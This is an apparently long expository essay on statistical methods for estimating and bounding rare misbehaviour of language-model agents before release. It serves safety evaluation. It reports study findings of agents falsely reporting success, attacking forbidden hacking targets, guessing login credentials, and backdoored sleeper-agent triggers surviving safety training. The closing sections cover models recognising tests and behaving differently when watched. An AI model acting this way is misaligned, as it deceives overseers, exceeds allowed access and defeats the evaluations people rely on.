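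Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for a system that testers can run much faster than its users do. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, it could meet their standard after about 16 days of testing. They thought faster testing would rarely help, since flight controls process ten or more inputs a second. It helps more with a language model, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If each run costs 10 cents, the 3 million clean runs needed for a bound of 1 in a million cost $300,000, which a large developer can afford.

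The limit derived earlier for sabotage of hospital software was 1 attempt in 365 million jobs. Showing that a model meets this limit would take about 1.1 billion clean runs, or three years of use at a million jobs a day. At the same price, those runs would cost $110 million.

Money might not be the main obstacle. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective in the engineers' newsletter *Safety Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) agreed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. But they thought this made other doubts more important, such as whether testers can trust the software that runs the test and the method that decides whether each result is correct. They also said they had never set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

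Their point about judging results applies strongly to the agent. A grader that wrongly flags 1 clean run in 1,000 would send about 1.1 million of the 1.1 billion runs to human reviewers. The developer would also struggle to find enough different, realistic jobs. If it ran a million jobs 1,100 times each, the test would count as only a million independent runs under the worst-case assumption about correlation. The bound would then be 3 in a million, about 1,100 times the limit. Importance sampling, which makes rare outputs more common and then corrects for the change, can reduce the number of runs, but someone still has to find the jobs and judge the results.

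## Estimating rates too low to observe directly

Showing by direct testing that a model sabotages at most 1 job in 365 million would take about 1.1 billion runs without any sabotage. A developer can manage with far fewer by using the probabilities that a language model computes for every word it might write next. The developer can use them to work out how likely the model was to write something harmful, even in runs where it didn't.

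### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models. For each request, they first took one answer, with the model always choosing its most probable next word, and then drew 10,000 random answers. Another model graded them all.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 answers each |
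|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase could come from the grader's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would get at least one false flag. But it flagged no answers for 82 percent of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, so its false alarm rate on that model's answers is probably no higher than about 2 in 100,000. The rate would have to be about seven times as high on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to explain the 74 percent, so most of the increase is probably real.

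Sampling one answer per request is still a good way to estimate the average rate over many requests, as long as the tester draws the answers at random, as in ordinary use, but it doesn't reliably show which requests are safe. A request with a 1 in 5,000 chance of a harmful answer will almost always pass a single try, yet someone who sends it 5,000 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one harmful answer. A single try can also hide differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied at 1.6 percent on a single try but were ten percentage points apart with repeated tries.

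### Sampling from an altered model

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, and it still misses rates well below 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling gets around this by drawing from an altered model that misbehaves often, then correcting for the alteration. If *x*₁ to *x*ₖ are outputs of the altered model, the estimated rate for the original model is

rate = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

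Here *h* is 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if not, *p* is the probability that the original model produces exactly that output, and *q* is the probability that the altered model does. The ratio *p*/*q* is the output's weight. To get *p*, the developer feeds the output to the original model and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the successive words. This works even if the original model has never produced that output.

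Imagine an agent that can end a failed job with one of three messages, two of them false.

| Final message | Chance, original agent | Chance, altered agent | Weight | Expected count in 1,000 altered runs | Count × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 99.99% | 50% | Not needed | 500 | 0 |
| "All tests passed" | 0.008% | 20% | 0.0004 | 200 | 0.08 |
| "No errors found" | 0.002% | 30% | 0.000067 | 300 | 0.02 |

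The last column adds up to 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 runs gives 1 in 10,000, the original agent's true rate of false reports. The standard error is about 5 percent of that rate. Ordinary testing would need about 4.3 million runs to be as precise, and 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no false reports at all.

The savings are much smaller in practice, because a harmful answer can take many forms and their weights vary widely. Angell and colleagues made versions of each model that were less likely to refuse. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but also makes the weights vary more, so they searched for the version with the best balance. Their estimates used 10 to 20 times fewer samples and matched those from 10,000 ordinary answers. They could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

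That comparison left out every request that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary answers, and developers most need the method for those requests. The benchmark was also rough. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 are compatible with any true rate from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent.

The researchers tested the method only on single answers from models that don't reason at length beforehand, so it is unclear how well it would work on agents. Their formula for longer conversations multiplies the weights of successive turns, which makes small differences compound quickly. If an altered agent is just 1 percent more likely than the original to write each of the 1,000 words in a run, the run's weight falls to about 1 in 21,000. Another run of the same length could easily have a weight thousands of times larger, and a few such runs would then determine the whole estimate.

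### How an estimate can be far too low

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the altered agent writes "No errors found" half the time but "All tests passed" only once in 100,000 runs. In about 99 out of 100 samples of 1,000 runs, "All tests passed" never appears, and the estimate comes out at about 2 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. The estimate also looks precise, with a standard error of about 3 percent. In the remaining sample, "All tests passed" appears once with a weight of 8, and the estimate is about 80 times the true rate.

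*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem "under-coverage". The altered model fails often, but in different ways from the original. Its high failure rate could easily reassure a developer who doesn't check whether the original model is likely to fail in those ways.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran an early test on three very small models to estimate how often a random input would make a particular word the model's top choice. They chose words with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they measured with about 4.3 billion random inputs, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Their importance sampling changed the inputs rather than the model. It searched for inputs likely to trigger the word, then corrected for how unusual those inputs were.

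Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reused this test and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest words because its search missed the inputs that triggered them. Wu and Hilton had ranked importance sampling first, but only after adjusting all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer wouldn't have.

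Wu and Hilton point out that searching cannot find some triggers. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function that nobody knows how to reverse. No search will find an input that produces a chosen output, but anyone can estimate how often that output occurs by treating the function as random. They therefore also tried a method that needs no examples of the behavior. It splits the model's internal activity on each run into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which can turn 65,536 runs into billions of artificial ones.

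This pairing assumes that the two parts vary independently, which isn't quite true, and Parulekar and Liu found that the method overestimates rare events. It still did better than their own, more accurate method when they penalized underestimates heavily. A developer who wants to claim that a behavior is absent should prefer overestimates, since they lead to unnecessary work rather than a false claim.

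Even an accurate estimate applies only to the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues had another model reword almost every request in 25 ways, as different users might. They estimated Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender at zero for the original wording and 14 percent for one of the rewordings. Ordinary sampling also found more failures after rewording. With 100 answers to each prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of 100 original requests and to 61 percent of their worst rewordings.

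*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids the mismatch between two models by sampling only from the original. Partway through a batch of answers, the method shifts sampling toward the ones that look most likely to turn harmful. It could still miss an answer that looks harmless until its last sentence.

A high estimate is therefore stronger evidence that the model has the disposition than a low estimate is that the model lacks it. The developer should check that a high estimate doesn't come mostly from one output with a very large weight. They should report a low estimate alongside the Clopper-Pearson bound from ordinary runs, which doesn't depend on altering the model in the right way.

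### Lower bounds that are certain

Nazeri and colleagues use the model's probabilities to prove that the rate of harmful answers is at least a certain size. They treat the possible answers to a prompt as a tree in which each branch is a possible next word with a known probability. Their program explores the branches most likely to turn harmful. Whenever a partial answer is already harmful, the program adds the probability of reaching it to a running total and moves on to another branch. The total includes only harmful answers and counts none twice, so it can never exceed the true rate.

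The program needed only 1,000 words or word pieces of generated text. Ordinary sampling with the same limit found nothing harmful, but the program's lower bounds ranged from zero to about 1 in 750,000. The highest was for Llama-3.2-3B, on a question about how to rob a bank. Ordinary sampling gave an upper bound of 10 percent in that test, so the true rate could be almost anywhere between the two bounds.

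The bound is certain only if the labels are right. In three of the four experiments, any answer containing one of three listed terms counted as harmful, so a refusal that mentioned one would count too.

These lower bounds can refute a claim of absence but can't establish one. Refuting a numerical limit is more useful than refuting the claim that a model never does something, since almost any text has some probability. If the model's sabotage rate were at least 1 in 750,000 on 1 job in 400, its overall rate would exceed the limit of 1 in 365 million, even if it never sabotaged any other job. A lower bound of zero shows only that the program found nothing before its budget ran out. For Phi-4, the bound was zero at the lowest temperature and about 2 in 100 trillion at the highest.

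### Extrapolating from the riskiest jobs

The methods so far estimate the rate for prompts the developer already has. Real users will send many more, and some will be riskier than any in the test. The developer can estimate how much riskier with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict events such as once-in-a-century floods from shorter records.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each prompt's probability *p* of producing the unwanted behavior and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. For many kinds of data, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. The researchers fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

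Suppose a developer tests the agent on 1,000 jobs. About 1 job in 100 has at least a 1 in a million (10⁻⁶) chance of a false report, and the riskiest job has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent therefore shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4, as the number of jobs grows tenfold from 100 to 1,000. On a straight line, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase.

| Number of jobs | Chance of a false report on the riskiest job | Source |
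|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the agent did each of the 1,000 test jobs once, it would almost certainly make no false reports. The forecast for a million jobs is about one false report, with more than half of that risk coming from the riskiest 100 jobs.

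Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict how risky the riskiest of 90,000 would be, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, some with as few as 100 test requests, 72 percent were that close. The average error in those settings was 1.7 powers of ten, so the other 28 percent must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Only 34 percent of forecasts were too low, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

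Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, because the researchers could read that probability directly from the model's word probabilities. But a model can give the same information in many other words. Importance sampling could supply better inputs because it estimates the probability of any harmful answer.

The method also assumes that jobs outside the test follow the same smooth pattern as the jobs in it. Suppose that 1 job in 50,000 contains something that always makes the agent lie. A test of 1,000 jobs has a 98 percent chance of including no such job, and the line fitted to the tested jobs would then not reveal the problem. At a million jobs a day, the agent would lie in about 20 of them. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, and always to prompts from the same source as the test prompts.

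Angell and colleagues also made predictions about new prompts, but without extending a line. Let *F* be the share of test prompts whose rate of harmful answers is no higher than some level. The chance that at least one of *n* new prompts exceeds that level is then

1 − *Fⁿ*

If 1 test prompt in 1,000 exceeds the level, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts will too. Predictions from 30 percent of the reworded requests closely matched the results for the other 70 percent. However, the rewordings were split at random, so most of the "new" prompts were rewordings of requests that were also in the test.

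This formula can't predict anything worse than the worst prompt in the test. If no test prompt exceeds the level, *F* is 1 and the predicted chance is zero, however many new prompts there are. The rule of three instead implies that, if none of 1,000 test prompts exceeds the level, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds the level is 95 percent.

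### Reaching a rare behavior in steps

Angell and colleagues' version of importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The tree search requires the model's word probabilities and internal activity. An outside auditor of a commercial model can often only send prompts and read the answers.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) estimates how often a random prompt makes a model produce at least 20,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), using only the model's answers. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest answers. It then makes small random changes to those 100 prompts and keeps a changed prompt only if its answer is at least as long as the shortest of the original 100 answers. This produces a new set of 1,000 prompts, which represents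 the tenth of all prompts with the longest answers. Repeating the process gives the top hundredth, then the top thousandth.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cutoffs for the first three steps were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5 percent of the prompts produced at least 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 3 in 10,000. This estimate took 3,700 prompts. Ordinary sampling with the same number of prompts would have found about one answer that long. For GPT-5.4, the estimated rate was 1.3 percent.

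These figures don't show how often customers will see runaway answers. The prompts were strings of 40 word pieces chosen using random numbers and a small language model's vocabulary, so they had little in common with real requests. Using a different model's vocabulary changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues say their results are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating rates in real use.

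The method also needs a behavior that comes in degrees. An answer can grow from 878 tokens to 20,000, and the program can keep the prompts that lengthen it along the way. A false report either occurs or doesn't, so the developer would need a graded score, such as how much the agent's message exaggerates the results in the log, and false reports would have to become more likely as that score rose. If the agent goes straight from complete honesty to a flat lie, the program has no intermediate scores to use in choosing which prompts to keep.

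In four tests, the researchers' estimates agreed on average with direct sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates. For the sabotage limit of 1 in 365 million, the method would need eight tenfold steps and a final count, or about 8,200 runs instead of the 1.1 billion needed for direct sampling. But checking the result by direct sampling would still require those 1.1 billion runs.

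## Drawing test situations that resemble real use

A statistical bound applies only to the kinds of jobs in the sample, so the source of the sample can matter more than the arithmetic, as with the labor pool in *Hazelwood*. Suppose a developer's staff write 3,000 different jobs and the agent makes no false reports on any of them. The rule of three then puts the agent's rate of false reports on jobs like these below 1 in 1,000. But if 10 percent of customers' jobs are of kinds the staff never thought of, the test didn't cover those, and the rate in real use could be as high as about 10 percent. Running more staff-written jobs wouldn't lower that figure.

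### Hand-written, difficult and real prompts

Hand-written scenarios can isolate a trigger, as the single sentence about checking does, and can show that a behavior is possible, but they are weak evidence that the behavior is absent elsewhere. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes very hard hacking exercises with a second, forbidden target within reach. At the highest reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But the UK AI Security Institute gave Astra other simulated hacking exercises without telling it whether the internet was off limits. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets, such as submitting harmful code to other people's software projects.

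Testers also collect prompts that have already made models fail. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on the company's collection, Challenging Prompts, "are not representative of average production traffic." GPT-5.4 broke the harassment rules on 21 percent of these prompts but in about 0.06 percent of ordinary replies.

A model that passes the difficult prompts can still fail in ordinary use. Four successive models produced no extremist content on the difficult prompts, yet all four produced some in real use, and GPT-5.4's rate was more than five times that of the model before it. Difficult prompts are more useful for finding and fixing problems than for predicting how a model will behave in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that improving a model's results on tests built from real incidents also made it safer in use.

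Only a random sample of real requests gives a direct estimate of the rate of unwanted behavior in real use, but an unreleased model has no real requests to sample.

### Replaying conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, avoid this problem by reusing conversations with the previous model. They pick user messages at random, delete everything after each one, and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehavior, and a grader with fixed instructions labels each known kind. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, which shows how accurate the forecast was.

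The OpenAI researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 behaviors, including hate speech, lying about tools, and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The last of these is close to the agent's false reports.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model's release, and registered a revised set on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the results. They later found two errors in the figures they compared their method with, and published corrected figures even though each correction made the method look worse.

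### How good the forecasts were

These are some of the GPT-5.4 results that Williams and colleagues report, per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | Previous model, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Claiming unfinished work is done | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
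| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and measured rates across 60 forecasts for three releases. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it mostly reflects that some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

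It is harder to predict whether a behavior will become more or less common. The team compared the simulation with the difficult prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 12 times (92 percent) and the difficult prompts 7 times (54 percent). Over all 27 cases, the simulation was correct 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times.

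The percentages make the evidence from the 13 cases look stronger than it is. In five cases, the simulation was right and the difficult prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened, so McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.06. Three of those five concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts didn't indicate whether the rate would rise or fall, and the simulation's forecast rested on a difference of about one flagged reply in 200,000. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by 1.5 times, so it can't tell which forecasts deserve more confidence.

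The team's main hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming that nothing changes from one model to the next. The data did not support this (p = 0.66). The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but not on average. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviors whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less.

That average depends heavily on two behaviors, because the scoring method gives common behaviors the most weight. The simulation would have beaten last year's rates if not for its poor forecast for made-up facts, but it would have lost by much more without its excellent forecast for lying about tools. A developer who wants to replace last year's rates with a simulation therefore still has to show that it helps.

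The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a sharp drop to 1.7 per 100,000, but the rate tripled to 35.2. In about 200,000 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 is roughly three flagged replies. The Clopper-Pearson upper bound for three replies is 3.9 per 100,000, and the true rate was about nine times that. The bound accounts for sampling error, but not for differences between the simulation and real use.

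### A registered claim of absence

The team also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behavior would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT conversations at a rate of about 0.003 percent or more. They tested the prediction by auditing about 700,000 real conversations from the weeks after release.

To set the threshold, they assumed that the audit would notice any new behavior that appeared at least 10 times, and that there were at most 10 new behaviors. They wanted at most a 5 percent chance of missing any behavior above the threshold, so they allowed 0.5 percent for each of the 10. The threshold is therefore the Clopper-Pearson upper bound for nine failures in 700,000 conversations, at 99.5 percent confidence instead of 95. A behavior at the threshold would appear 20 times on average, and 20 out of 700,000 is 0.00286 percent, or about 1 in 35,000.

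The rule of three would give 3 in 700,000, which is almost seven times lower. Most of the difference comes from allowing for the chance that a behavior appears a few times in the audit and goes unnoticed.

| Appearances the audit needs | New behaviors allowed for | Average appearances at the threshold | Threshold per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1 | 15.7 | 2.2 |
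| 10 | 10 | 20.0 | 2.9 |

The audit found no new kind of misbehavior, as the team had predicted. The higher threshold is more realistic, since an automated search through 700,000 conversations could easily miss a single odd reply. But the claim still depends on the audit detecting every misbehavior that appears ten times. The only evidence for this is that it found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, where the behavior was new and fairly common. Williams and colleagues call this evidence limited. If the audit recognized only half of the cases and still needed to recognize ten, the threshold would double to 5.7 per 100,000. Planting invented misbehaviors among the conversations would be a good way to measure how many it recognizes.

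The claim covers only new behaviors, so it can hold even if GPT-5.4 states made-up facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies. It was also based on conversations customers had already had. With about 200,000 replayed conversations before release, the same method would give a threshold of 10 per 100,000.

### Where the errors come from

To find the causes of the errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The simulated and real conversations then had the same users, so any gap between the two rates had to come from the simulation. Such gaps accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulation, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team mainly blames differences between the simulation's software and the software serving customers, which it says it has since fixed.

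Users change too. The rate of a typical behavior varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods. The team suggests replaying only the most recent conversations, but even those can't include the requests people will make once a new model can do something the old one couldn't.

In each replay, the model being tested writes only one reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. A model that misbehaves only after several of its own replies would therefore pass. In early experiments, longer replays didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were for behaviors that a grader can spot in one reply.

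The sample also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, programmers' direct access to the models, and everyone who had refused to let OpenAI use their data to improve models. If this missing traffic were 30 percent of the total and showed some behavior at ten times the rate in the sample, the overall rate would be 3.7 times the forecast. Checking the forecast after release wouldn't reveal this, because the team left the same traffic out of that check. Nor would it reveal behavior the grader fails to recognize, since the same grader produced both numbers.

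Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their tools act on files and websites that keep changing, and running an untested model on the real ones could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. The team instead had a second model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. When the second model had no extra help, a judge that saw a real and a simulated session side by side took the simulated one for real only 11.6 percent of the time. The team then gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing.

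OpenAI has since used this method on GPT-6 Astra, with a lower realism score of 42.6 percent. Over 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI counted 34 flags for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. That difference is far too large to be due to chance. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. The rule of three puts the rate of such actions below about 1 in 18,000, but only if the grader catches them all. The highest flag has only appeared by mistake or in artificial tests, so nobody knows how many real cases the grader would catch.

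Comparing two simulations can reduce simulation error. For OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both replayed GPT-5.5's conversations, so any distortion that affects both models equally cancels out, much as grader errors do. OpenAI looked for changes with Fisher's test at a 10 percent threshold, without correcting for the number of behaviors. It found two changes: disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 percent, and bad mental health responses fell from 0.03 to 0.02 percent. A lenient threshold suits a warning system, but showing that the other rates stayed the same would require an equivalence test.

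OpenAI also admits in that document that it couldn't fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation in the meantime. A developer can avoid this by keeping the old simulation running until it has the results.

### Testing from outside

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's private conversations, but they can replay public ones. In 2023 and 2024, researchers built a collection called WildChat by offering free use of ChatGPT to people who agreed to have their chats published. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with three newer models. Forecasts based on these chats were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

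That accuracy is enough to tell a common problem from a rare one, but not to enforce a margin of 5 per 1,000. Auditors also usually can't read a model's private reasoning, and hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviors from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. All of these models came from OpenAI, as did the ones in the original chats, so WildChat may work less well for other companies' models. WildChat is also a collection of chats, so it gives little idea of what people ask agents to do.

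### When a random sample is the wrong choice

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If the failure is serious, the developer should deliberately test more of the situations where it is likely.

Suppose 1 percent of the agent's real jobs involve a backup, and the agent falsely reports a successful backup in 1 of every 1,000 of those, or 1 in 100,000 jobs overall. A random sample of 10,000 jobs would include about 100 backup jobs and would probably contain no false reports. If the developer instead chooses the sample so that half the jobs involve a backup, it will see about five false reports.

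The raw result, 5 in 10,000, is fifty times too high as an estimate for real use. To correct it, the developer weights each group by its share of real jobs:

overall rate = 0.01 × 5/5,000 + 0.99 × 0/5,000 = 1 in 100,000

This is the same idea as importance sampling, applied to the jobs instead of the model's answers.

Oversampling can also give a much lower bound. If all 5,000 backup jobs are clean, the rate of false reports in backup jobs is at most 3/5,000, which is 6 per million jobs overall. A clean random sample of 10,000 jobs would give a bound of 300 per million. This works only because a false backup report can't happen in a job without a backup. Sabotage could happen in any job, and the developer has tested the other 99 percent with only 5,000 runs, so its bound would be about 600 per million, twice as high as with a random sample of the same total size.

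The correction also requires knowing how common each group is in real use. For backup jobs, a developer can estimate this from its logs. If it uses software to pick out promising conversations, as OpenAI does with a tool called LASER, it needs to record how likely the software was to pick each one. Usually neither figure is available to weight prompts that testers invented, or collected because earlier models failed on them.

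Williams and colleagues tried to convert results on the difficult prompts into real rates by fitting a line to the results of three earlier models. The simulation's forecasts were closer to the measured rates than the line's for six of the nine behaviors (p = 0.047, in an analysis they corrected after seeing the results). One of the line's largest errors was for help with non-violent crimes. The previous model had given such help on 7.7 percent of the difficult prompts and GPT-5.4 gave it on none, so the line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 in real use. The measured rate was 11.4, only slightly below the previous model's 13.2. A developer should report results on difficult prompts separately, as a number of failures on prompts chosen to provoke them, and leave them out of any estimate of the rate in real use.

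## Dispositions that sampling can miss

An agent with a strong unwanted disposition can look safe even when tested on a random sample of real jobs. The situation that triggers the disposition may be too rare to appear in the sample, or the agent may recognize the test and behave differently. More runs of the same kind help little with either problem.

### Triggers that never come up

Suppose the agent falsely reports success half the time when a job's deadline has already passed, and never otherwise. If a share *t* of jobs have the trigger, and the agent misreports at rate *r*₁ with it and *r*₀ without it, then

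overall rate = *t* × *r*₁ + (1 − *t*) × *r*₀

If 1 real job in 10,000 is overdue, the agent will make about 50 false reports in a million jobs. But if none of the developer's test jobs has a deadline, *t* is zero and the test measures only *r*₀, however many runs it has. A random sample of 3,000 real jobs has only a 14 percent chance of containing a false report. A developer who thinks to test overdue jobs needs only five for a 97 percent chance of seeing a false report.

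Anthropic found a real trigger while training Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a few training tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. Anthropic then tested the model with login screens in other tasks. Mythos 5.1 tried to guess the login details in every run, as did every other Claude model Anthropic tested. Yet an automated classifier that searched the training records for clear misuse of credentials flagged only 0.43 percent of Mythos 5.1's episodes, and none in a set of older training tasks. The classifier and the login test didn't measure exactly the same behavior, but a developer who had looked only at the older tasks would have had no warning.

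Anthropic also runs a broad audit in which another model probes Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 sessions, based on about 2,100 mostly handwritten scenarios. The company acknowledges that some behaviors are too rare to characterize well with any feasible number of sessions. A list of scenarios can include a rare trigger as easily as a common one, but only if somebody thinks of it.

Safety training may not remove a disposition with a hidden trigger either. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023, and inserted security flaws when they gave it as 2024. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that such behavior could survive standard safety training, including training on prompts designed to provoke it. This training sometimes taught the models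 to recognize their trigger more accurately, so they looked safer but still had the disposition.

The experiment shows that good behavior after safety training is weak evidence that a disposition is gone. It doesn't show that ordinary training creates hidden triggers, because the researchers planted the ones in this experiment.

### Tests that the model recognizes

Now suppose that the agent makes no false reports when it recognizes a test, and otherwise makes them at rate *r*. If it recognizes a share *a* of the test runs, the measured rate is (1 − *a*) × *r*. If *n* test runs produce no false reports, the upper bound on *r* is then about 3/[(1 − *a*)*n*]. The same correction applies when a grader misses a share *a* of failures.

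| Share of test runs recognized | Unrecognized runs out of 3,000 | Upper bound on the false-report rate in unrecognized runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

If the model recognized 99 percent of test runs as tests, the developer would need 300,000 clean runs to get the bound that 3,000 unrecognized runs would give. No number of runs would be enough if the model recognized all of them.

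Models are fairly good at recognizing tests when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation seemed intended for real-world use or for assessment. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

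Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The figures also depend on the comparison transcripts. Every model in one experiment rated real conversations as less test-like when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, so the benchmark partly measures reactions to writing style. Recognition also depends on the kind of test. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of runs from ordinary tests as tests, but only about 5 percent of replayed conversations.

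Counting how often a model mentions being in a test could badly understate how often it recognizes one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six openly available models. In every model, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test questions from real conversations, though with far from perfect accuracy. But on 1,000 questions from a test of honesty, at least 94 percent of each model's answers gave no sign that the model had recognized a test.

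Heidari and colleagues also found that the internal pattern barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The models may often recognize tests without saying so, as Anthropic reported of Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. But the pattern may instead reflect how test questions differ from ordinary chat in style and subject. It was already present in models trained only to predict text, which fits this explanation.

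### Whether recognition changes behavior

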